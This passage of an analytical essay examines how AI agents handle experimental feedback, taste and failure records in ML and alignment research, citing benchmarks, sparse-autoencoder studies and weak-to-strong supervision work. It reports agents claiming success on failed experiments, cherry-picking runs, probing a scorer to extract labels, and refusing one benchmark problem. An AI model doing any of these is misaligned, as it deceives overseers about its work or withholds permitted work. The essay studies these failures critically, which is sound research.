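*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models use such feedback. Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. *TasteVal* gives every model the same problems, so it tests only the last two skills. The researchers wrote eight machine learning problems and kept them unpublished so that no model could have read a solution.

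They did publish one problem that they left out of the test. The task is to select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss over the nine languages. Every language counts equally, but there are 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. An equal share for each language would be about 55 million tokens, so the Zulu pages would have to appear between four and five times. An experiment can settle whether that is better than giving Zulu a smaller share.

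The model under test describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on one H100 graphics processor and reports the result, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of processor time within five days. The model receives its scores on one dataset, and its final score comes from a held-out dataset.

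Twenty-four experts worked under the same rules with the same coding agent, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

### Turning scores into efficiency

Two attempts seldom end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. Suppose the best expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that reaches 1.0 after 20 hours has a compute multiplier of 40/20 = 2, even if its score improves later. A model that takes 40 hours to reach its final score of 0.6, which the expert reached after 10 hours, has a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. The researchers average the multipliers across problems using a geometric mean, so a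 4 on one problem and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 1.7, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight problems and a model's multiplier can vary greatly from problem to problem. Both models refused to work on one of the eight. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

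The comparison disadvantages the model in one respect, because it sets the average of the model's six attempts against the best human attempt. The 2.3 figure is also partly indirect. A direct comparison doesn't count anything a model achieves beyond the expert's best score, so the researchers compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the result using Opus 5.0's multiplier.

A model can be 2.3 times as efficient without getting results 2.3 times as good. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, while their final scores, measured from a weak starting solution, have doubled about every 15 months. Improvements probably become harder to find late in an attempt, so a slightly better score can be equivalent to many more hours of work. The optimizers showed a similar pattern, with a small difference in loss corresponding to a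 large difference in training tokens.

### What the models did with the feedback

Opus 5.5's result is good evidence for the reply, because any bias the model took from published papers did not stop it from finding good solutions to new problems faster than specialists. But the specialists had read many of the same papers, so the comparison would not reveal a bias that people and models share.

Agents with access to results also don't always learn from them. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, had the same 40 hours and the same reports, but its multiplier was 0.07, meaning the best expert would have matched its final result in about 3 hours. Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and then mostly adjusted its settings. Newer models kept finding improvements for longer. After the first 30 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts still found something better, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

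Even the strong models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than random variation. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An agent that works this way will sometimes keep a useless change or drop a useful one because of chance differences between runs. It will then record these mistakes in its log and plan its next experiments from them.

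The researchers also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Unlike in the test of 288 code changes, the models were given earlier results from the same attempt. The researchers measured each error relative to the usual change from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change in score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.21. The best models' average error was about halfway between the two. So earlier results from the same attempt help models predict scores, but agents still have to run most experiments to learn how they turn out.

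All eight problems give a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote versions that hid the scores and did not explain how the final mark was calculated. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four problems, either drop could be due to chance. No expert attempted these versions, so we don't know how much human performance would have fallen.

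### The choice of problem

The main omission is the choice of problem. Someone else had decided that each question was worth 40 hours, made sure that progress was possible and written the scoring program. Running experiments efficiently does little for a researcher who spends a year on a question with no good answer. The lack of published failures could do more harm to the choice of problem, because papers seldom mention abandoned projects and an agent gets no feedback until it has committed to a project.

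Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the solutions were. They had a model with web access sort 540 final submissions into four classes: existing recipes with new settings, combinations of published parts, published parts with a structural change, and solutions with at least one new part. None of the submissions had a new part, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient attempts, including failed and rejected ones. The experts' submissions were similar, with 72% combining published parts, 8% changing the structure of one, and none inventing one. This may simply be because forty hours on one processor favors combination over invention. Still, the models did well by searching among published ideas, so the test is weak evidence of how they would judge kinds of ideas that nobody has published.

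### Choosing which candidates to run

Agents can write programs much faster than they can run them, so they have to leave most of their ideas untested. Foster and colleagues studied the choice of which programs to run, using an agent that repeatedly modifies its best program so far. At each step, Qwen3.6-27B wrote 15 modified versions and then compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. In the comparison condition, the agent ran one of the 15 at random. The study covered 20 tasks, with ten attempts per task and 24 hours on one graphics processor per attempt.

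The average scores mentioned earlier (0.684 for random choice, 0.711 for choosing by reading the programs and 0.729 with pilot runs) are on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. By reading alone, the agent took 14.9 hours to reach the score that random choice reached in 24 hours. With pilot runs, it first spent up to five minutes testing simplified versions of the candidates, so it started more slowly and took 15.5 hours to reach that score. The advantage is modest. An attempt with either method beat an attempt without it about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals only just exclude 50%.

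To find out what perfect choices would have achieved, Foster and colleagues also ran all 15 candidates at every step, kept the one with the best validation score, and counted only that one against the agent's budget. The average score was 0.748. Reading the programs captured about 42% of the possible gain, and pilot runs about 70%. Closing the remaining gap between 0.748 and 1 would take better candidates or a better way of searching.

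Short pilot runs gave most of the benefit of long ones. In a separate test on pairs of programs, single models that only read the code picked the better program 65% to 67% of the time. Five-minute pilots raised this to 79%, and four-hour pilots to 84%. But a pilot can also make a good idea look bad. Choices became much worse when the agent saved time by removing the learning-rate schedule or the data augmentation (random alterations to the training examples), because many of the programs depended on them. The student who dropped five ideas after a week or two each may have made the same mistake.

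In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had tried something similar with older models. They collected 895 programs that agents had written for 26 Kaggle tasks and formed 18,438 pairs from them. DeepSeek-V3.2 read both programs in a pair, along with a written description of the data, and picked the better one 61.5% of the time. When it ranked five programs, it put the best one first 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

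When the programs were actually run, choosing the one with the higher score on its own validation data identified the better one on the hidden test data only 72.2% of the time. The model's reading therefore improved on guessing about half as much as hours of computing did. An agent that trusts every result will draw the wrong conclusion from more than a quarter of such comparisons.

Zheng and colleagues built an agent that wrote ten candidates at a time and ran only the most promising. It reached its best performance in a sixth of the time allowed to an ordinary agent. This is a much larger gain than the 1.6-fold speedup of Foster and colleagues, but it comes from five tasks with three attempts each. Zheng and colleagues also gave the model a description of the data prepared in advance, whereas Foster and colleagues gave it the agent's earlier programs and their scores, and found that its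 choices improved when it was given more of them. Part of that agent's judgment therefore came from its own experimental record, as one would expect if the reply is right.

### Sixty runs in the wrong directions

Feedback has a limit that none of these experiments measured, which is that it corrects an agent only about the directions it tries. Suppose an agent can work on four parts of a training recipe. It starts with an estimate of how often a change to each part will help, and it always works on the part with the highest current estimate. The real rates are different:

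| Part of the recipe | Starting estimate | Real success rate | Average runs until the estimate falls to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 10% | 30 |
| Learning-rate schedule | 40% | 10% | 20 |
| Architecture | 30% | 10% | 10 |
| Optimizer | 20% | 40% | never tried |

Each starting estimate carries as much weight as ten earlier runs, so 50% counts as 5 successes in 10. After 30 more runs with 3 successes, the estimate for training data is 8/40, or 20%. The agent will not experiment with the optimizer until the other three estimates all fall to 20%, which takes 60 runs on average.

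If the agent is limited to 40 runs, it has about one chance in eight of testing an optimizer change. It will typically find about 4 improvements, whereas ten runs on each part would have found 7 on average. The agent's log will look exemplary because it shows evidence steadily correcting three overestimates, but it contains nothing that could correct the one underestimate.

The example also shows that underrating one direction relative to the others does more harm than overrating all of them. If all four starting estimates were 20 points higher, the agent would reach the optimizer after about 20 runs instead of 60, because the other estimates would have to fall only to 40%. An agent that overrates every direction soon gets results below its estimates and switches to another direction. General optimism, the error that Lee expects from missing failures, therefore does little damage to an agent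 whose experiments take little time and compute, and it may even widen the agent's search.

An uneven literature could mislead an agent about which experiments to run first. In the earlier example of invented methods, optimizers looked worse than training data only because researchers published more of the failed optimizers. An agent that started from those papers could put optimizers last and never discover the mistake. Publishing the failures of only one kind of idea might be worse for such an agent than publishing none.

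How much this matters depends on how much weight the agent gives its starting estimates and how many runs it can do. If it gave them the weight of only two runs, it would reach the optimizer after about 12. Reserving a few runs for every direction would also help, as would records from earlier projects. A laboratory whose experiments take 15 minutes can run enough of them to recover from a poor starting choice. If each run trains a large language model for weeks, the laboratory may have time for only three or four, and the starting estimates will almost entirely determine what the agent tries.

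Real agents are less mechanical than this one, but they can also concentrate on what already looks good. The agent that Foster and colleagues used always modifies its highest-scoring program. In a large experiment with hundreds of agents, described below, agents that could see one another's scores focused on an early leader instead of exploring. An idea that no agent proposes has, in effect, a starting estimate of zero. Outside machine learning, Bao and colleagues found that models propose hypotheses of no effect even less often than scientists do.

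### When agents report their own failures

The reply also depends on agents recording their failures accurately. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had language models try to take four machine learning ideas from proposal to paper with as little human help as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and two Claude models from 2025 wrote and ran the code. Three of the four projects failed. The fourth led to a paper accepted at a conference for research by AI systems, and its main finding was that a plausible method for detecting jailbreaks does not work reliably.

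Across the projects, the models repeatedly reported success when the experiments had plainly failed. According to Trehan and Chopra, this happened because the evaluating model relied on the coding model's reports, which emphasised whatever had gone well, instead of the raw logs. They suspect that training models to be agreeable also makes them interpret results favourably. In most cases, a person had to decide that a failed experiment was over.

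Even if every result in a record of failures were honest, the record would be unreliable if the experiments did not properly test the ideas listed. One project was meant to combine two published methods for planning with a learned model of an environment. After training hit a time limit with only 1% of its steps completed, the coding model replaced the planned method with a simpler, standard one. A log entry that listed the original idea as tested, whether as a success or a failure, would have been false. In another case, the models were ready to test a hypothesis against a baseline that performed 95% below its published level, which is so weak that almost any new method would have beaten it.

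Trehan and Chopra ran only four projects, used models that are now old, and did not count how often each fault occurred. But other tests have found similar problems. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark whose developers found invented or invalid results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. It also describes agents that ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset and barely mentioned this. Most of the claimed improvement came from this improper selection. An agent can produce an apparent gain this way much faster than the student who tuned her procedure forty times.

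Agents can also be careful. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes a group of agents that tested a theoretical prediction about microwave pulses in diamond. Their first experiment agreed with the prediction, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had been drifting. The agents therefore classed this result as inconclusive and changed the procedure without loosening their criteria for success. The new experiment also supported the prediction. This is one case from a paper written to present the system, but the agents made the kind of check that Fable 5.1 usually omitted in TasteVal.

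### A community of 936 agents

The largest body of evidence on this question comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, about two thirds of them on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes the results in detail.

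In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all and often within hours. Across all the studies, 22.6% reported that their main hypothesis was supported, about half the share among the Registered Reports in psychology. The comparison is loose, because the agents worked in another field and may have chosen less likely hypotheses. Still, the result shows that agents trained on a literature full of successes can write up many failures. It may have helped that the community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. Agents then cited negative results as often as positive ones.

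The agents were much worse at interpreting what they reported. In 68% of 552 abstracts with null results, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. An experiment can easily be too small to detect an effect, so the next agent to read such an abstract may conclude that an idea doesn't work when nobody has tested it properly. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One group exceeded a limit on requests to a model and plotted the thousands of resulting errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

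While reviewing was suspended, an agent that edited the community's journal read the code behind three waiting submissions and found that in each case it did not do what the paper claimed, which was not apparent from the text. One program replaced failed attempts with the correct answer, so its results could not show a failure. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, discovered that answers had leaked into the test and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not significantly better than chance.

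Referees that read only the text did less well. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these openly described the limitation. In another test, an agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the stored data. Checks based on criticisms the referees had called major overturned the study's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and checks based on minor ones did so in 24 of 120. It was therefore hard to tell from reading a criticism whether it was fatal, but running the check settled the question.

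This was possible because the agents had saved their code and output files. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, notes that the researchers have released the whole archive. A laboratory that wants later agents to learn from failed experiments would need to keep its agents' code and output files too. If it stores only the agents' summaries, it may preserve the false successes that Trehan and Chopra saw and the premature verdicts of "no effect" in the 936 studies, with no way to tell them from sound results.

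## Automating alignment research, where success is harder to measure

Re-running stored code settled many of the doubts about the 936 agents' studies, because a program could recompute the results. Alignment research often has no result to recompute. The field tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out whether they do, even when nobody is watching or when a system is more capable than the people checking it. Some researchers train models not to deceive users, some study what happens inside a neural network, and others work on arguments about whether a system is safe to release.

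### Plans to hand over the work

Anthropic's research page *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a plan for automating part of this work. (Jiaxin Wen also led the study of paired published methods.) Wen and colleagues write that the field has far more promising directions than researchers, so working on a well-specified problem leaves less time for vaguer, riskier ones. They want teams of agents to take over the well-specified problems so that people can work on the rest. One of these problems is how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. A general solution might later help people supervise agents on problems that have no clear score.

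Such a plan depends more on research taste for some problems than for others. If every attempt gets a reliable score, agents can try hundreds of ideas and keep the best, and Wen and colleagues suggest that variety may then matter more than taste. Without a score, an agent's sense of what is promising determines where months of work go, and little will correct it if it is wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute list choosing between research directions among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed (*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, 2026), so an agent that learned this skill from people's approval would learn their mistakes too.

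### Research that people can judge only by thinking about it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A measured score improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments are sound, and explanations fit the data and predict new results | Testing whether a model pretends to share its trainers' goals |
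| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | Working out how a future system might become dangerous |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two. Alignment experiments run at computer speed, often need less computing than capabilities research, and give researchers full access to a model's internals, which neuroscientists don't have with brains. He worries more about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of settling questions in fields such as philosophy and futurism.

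He proposes to automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who miss them can find them with an AI's help. This would measure progress on planted mistakes, but someone would still have to judge whether the method also catches unplanted ones.

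Carlsmith also gives two reasons why errors may be worse in alignment than elsewhere. A failed training run costs money and can be repeated, but a mistake in the argument that a system is safe may not allow a second attempt. The field is also young, so models have few examples of good work to learn from and few experts to give feedback, and those experts disagree about which existing work is good. A LessWrong commenter replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research* was more pessimistic, arguing that alignment may never be as easy to automate as capabilities research, however much effort goes into it. Capabilities research can ultimately be tested against measures such as revenue, whereas alignment relies on human judgment that may be wrong. The commenter seems right about the final goal, but experiments can test claims about many individual alignment methods.

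### A promising tool and a simple rival

Sparse autoencoders show what can happen when researchers finally make such a test. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A single number in the list seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, which may have more than 100,000 entries. If x is the activation and f lists how strongly each pattern is present, the network reconstructs the activation as

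x̂ = W · f + b

and training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ · (number of nonzero entries in f)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few patterns. Researchers hoped that each pattern, called a latent, would match one concept in the model, such as violence or a question mark. If so, they could read off which concepts the model was using, perhaps including an intention to deceive.

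A linear probe is much simpler. It computes one weighted sum of the numbers in x, with weights fitted to labelled examples, and uses that sum to decide whether a concept is present. A probe can find only concepts that somebody has labelled in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels and so might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers could not check the dictionaries directly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested them on a practical task, recognising when a user intends harm, and posted the results in March 2025. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks attached, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with different jailbreaks. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the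 words in a dangerous instruction.

The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the new prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to pick up quirks of the training data. But the linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new ones, which left almost no room for improvement. The best single latent could not even fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Further training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

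One reason seems to be that the autoencoder discarded some of the information that a linear probe needs. In another test, the team fitted the probe to the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x, and its score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on new ones.

The latents did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the latents that best separated the two kinds of prompt responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before the final comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the same clues, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of the autoencoders.

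### Why the team gave it lower priority

Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also considered other groups' negative results on using sparse autoencoders to make models forget information and to steer their behaviour. Most of the successes with clear baselines were on narrow or contrived tasks. They argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, convincing cases where they beat other methods should be easier to find. They lowered the priority of basic work on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them, but kept them for exploring data and puzzling model behaviour.

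Some evidence did favor sparse autoencoders. A team at Anthropic had found that they were slightly better at detecting biological misuse when the team took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods matched several of their apparent advantages, including the ability to find faults in a dataset. In a forum post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they repeatedly found promising results that disappeared once they had a strong baseline. The optimizer and fluid-simulation papers also relied on weak baselines.

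Later work cast doubt on how researchers had measured progress. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. In the conference version, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. Real activations may behave differently, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains the right concepts. An agent that spent a year improving the reconstruction could have reported steady progress without getting closer to the goal.

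Smith and colleagues got a clear score but could not answer the more important question of whether their sparse autoencoders had learned the model's concepts badly or "harmful intent" is not a single concept inside the model. They also became unsure whether even a perfect sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on new data. Recording only that "sparse autoencoders don't work" would therefore overstate what they found.

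### What a model would have learned from the favourable papers

The February 2025 version of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions several earlier successes, including removing bias from classifiers and finding flaws in a model trained to predict people's preferences. Each was a detailed study of a single example, and the baselines varied in rigour. The paper also notes that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on practical tasks. A model that had read only the favourable papers would have had good reason to predict that a sparse autoencoder would beat a linear probe on new jailbreaks.

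But the DeepMind team predicted that too. Its members had trained many sparse autoencoders and knew of problems that someone who had read only the published successes would not, such as latents that respond to no clear concept. A model that made the same prediction would have judged no worse than these specialists. The literature may have misled everyone mainly because few people had made careful comparisons, in which case there were few failures to publish. Or other researchers may have made such comparisons, gotten poor results and not published them, and nobody can tell how many did.

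Researchers could examine this by asking a model whose training data ended in 2024 to predict the result of the DeepMind test, first with only the favourable papers and then with the known problems added. A single prediction would be weak evidence, so they would need to repeat the exercise for perhaps 50 alignment methods later compared with strong baselines. Finding 50 might be difficult in such a small field.

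### Agents on a problem with a score

The Anthropic plan starts with a problem that does have a score. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels training examples for a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak teacher, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on the correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean the student reached 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean it reached 79.4%.

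Wen and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for a total of 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Several directions the researchers had expected to fail worked well, so running the experiments was better than relying on the researchers' taste.

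The agents had several advantages over the researchers. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit unlimited answers for scoring. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best, and some changed one answer at a time to learn the correct label from the score. Wen and colleagues therefore wanted ideas tested on entirely different data.

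The researchers tested two of the ideas on mathematics and programming, allowing changes to the settings but not to the method. The best idea worked in both. The other worked in mathematics but failed in programming, because it relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which are worse there. In the most realistic test, the team tried a high-scoring idea, though not the best one, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect they had not drawn out the model's preferences well enough, so the result does not rule out the idea at that scale.

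Wen and colleagues suggest using the agents' logs, which include every dead end, to train later agents.

### Pulled towards the published method

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a later study from the same programme, covered more kinds of alignment problem. This is the study with 30 ideas from human researchers. Its agents looked for training methods against ten faults, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy, here meaning giving way to a user's false belief. For each fault, the leading method improved the score on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

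The agents kept returning to the approaches that dominated the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the approach of one 2023 paper, and the best method closed only 26% of the gap to a perfect score, the smallest improvement for any of the ten faults. A further experiment gave mixed evidence on whether the narrow search was to blame. When the researchers made agents propose more novel methods, the scores were as good or better. In a separate audit, which simulates longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better against power-seeking but worse against sycophancy.

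Human guidance also had mixed results. In the weak-to-strong study, nine agents did much better when the researchers gave each a different broad direction, because otherwise most of them converged on similar ideas. In the later study, which used a newer model and began with a survey of the literature, starting from a researcher's specific idea made no difference. People may be more useful for getting agents to explore different ideas than for choosing the best idea.

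Taste is also less necessary when experiments are short and take little compute. Each method in Chen and colleagues' main study trained for about 30 minutes on one processor. They expect that some serious faults will appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make it impossible to try hundreds of ideas, so they call for models that forecast whether a method will work before anyone runs it. These models would be most useful where there are the fewest past results to train or check them.

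### Twice as fast on well-specified tasks

Other research at Anthropic appears to be speeding up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that this main estimate is based on an index of benchmark scores. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

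The qualifier "well-specified" matters because a benchmark can include only tasks that somebody knows how to score. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier work. Suppose well-specified tasks take up 80% of the time in a capabilities project and 40% in an alignment project, and agents learn to do them four times as fast. The capabilities project would then take 40% of its former time and the alignment project 70%. These shares are invented, but if alignment research contains more work that nobody can score, the same agents will speed it up less.

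METR has also tested models on less clearly defined work, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The plans for alignment require similar work. Wen and colleagues expect the design of evaluations to become the main bottleneck, and Carlsmith gives philosophy as an example of conceptual research. But models are getting better at designing evaluations. Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

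*AI Takeoff*, a forecast posted by ronbodkin (2026), shows how much may depend on this difference. It separates predicting whether a small experiment's result will hold at a larger scale, a skill that experiments can train, from judging whether a measure reflects the real goal. The forecast considers two rates of improvement for the second skill, both of them guesses. If the second skill improves as fast as the first, the forecast has AI surpassing the top human experts in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029.

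### Forums, and errors that agents share

Alignment researchers may publish more of their failures than other machine learning researchers do, but nobody appears to have counted the failures that either group publishes. Smith and colleagues posted their findings informally because they thought them unsuitable for a paper. Models that learn from such posts may have a less skewed view of alignment methods than of optimizers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* both appeared at a major conference, but they concern a famous method rather than a new idea that somebody abandoned.

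The field's small size may cancel any advantage the forums give. A few much-discussed posts can bias a model for or against a whole approach. A model given only the critical reports of 2025 might dismiss sparse autoencoders altogether, a conclusion Smith and colleagues warned against. Such an error would probably average out across a few hundred comparable results, but alignment research has few results that can be compared directly.

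Mistakes may also last longer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in most sciences a wrong belief eventually leads to a failed prediction, as the theory that light travels through an invisible "aether" did. In alignment, that failure could be the release of a dangerous system that everyone thought was safe. An agent can correct its estimates by running experiments only if the experiments' scores reflect what matters.

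Running more studies may not help if they share a weakness. Suppose five studies examine a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly finding it safe. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong only 0.03% of the time. But if half of that 20% comes from an assumption that all five share, they will all be wrong about 10% of the time. Agents that run on the same model and have read the same favourable papers are likely to share assumptions. A published failure of a method that several of the studies rely on would give people a reason not to count those studies as separate evidence.
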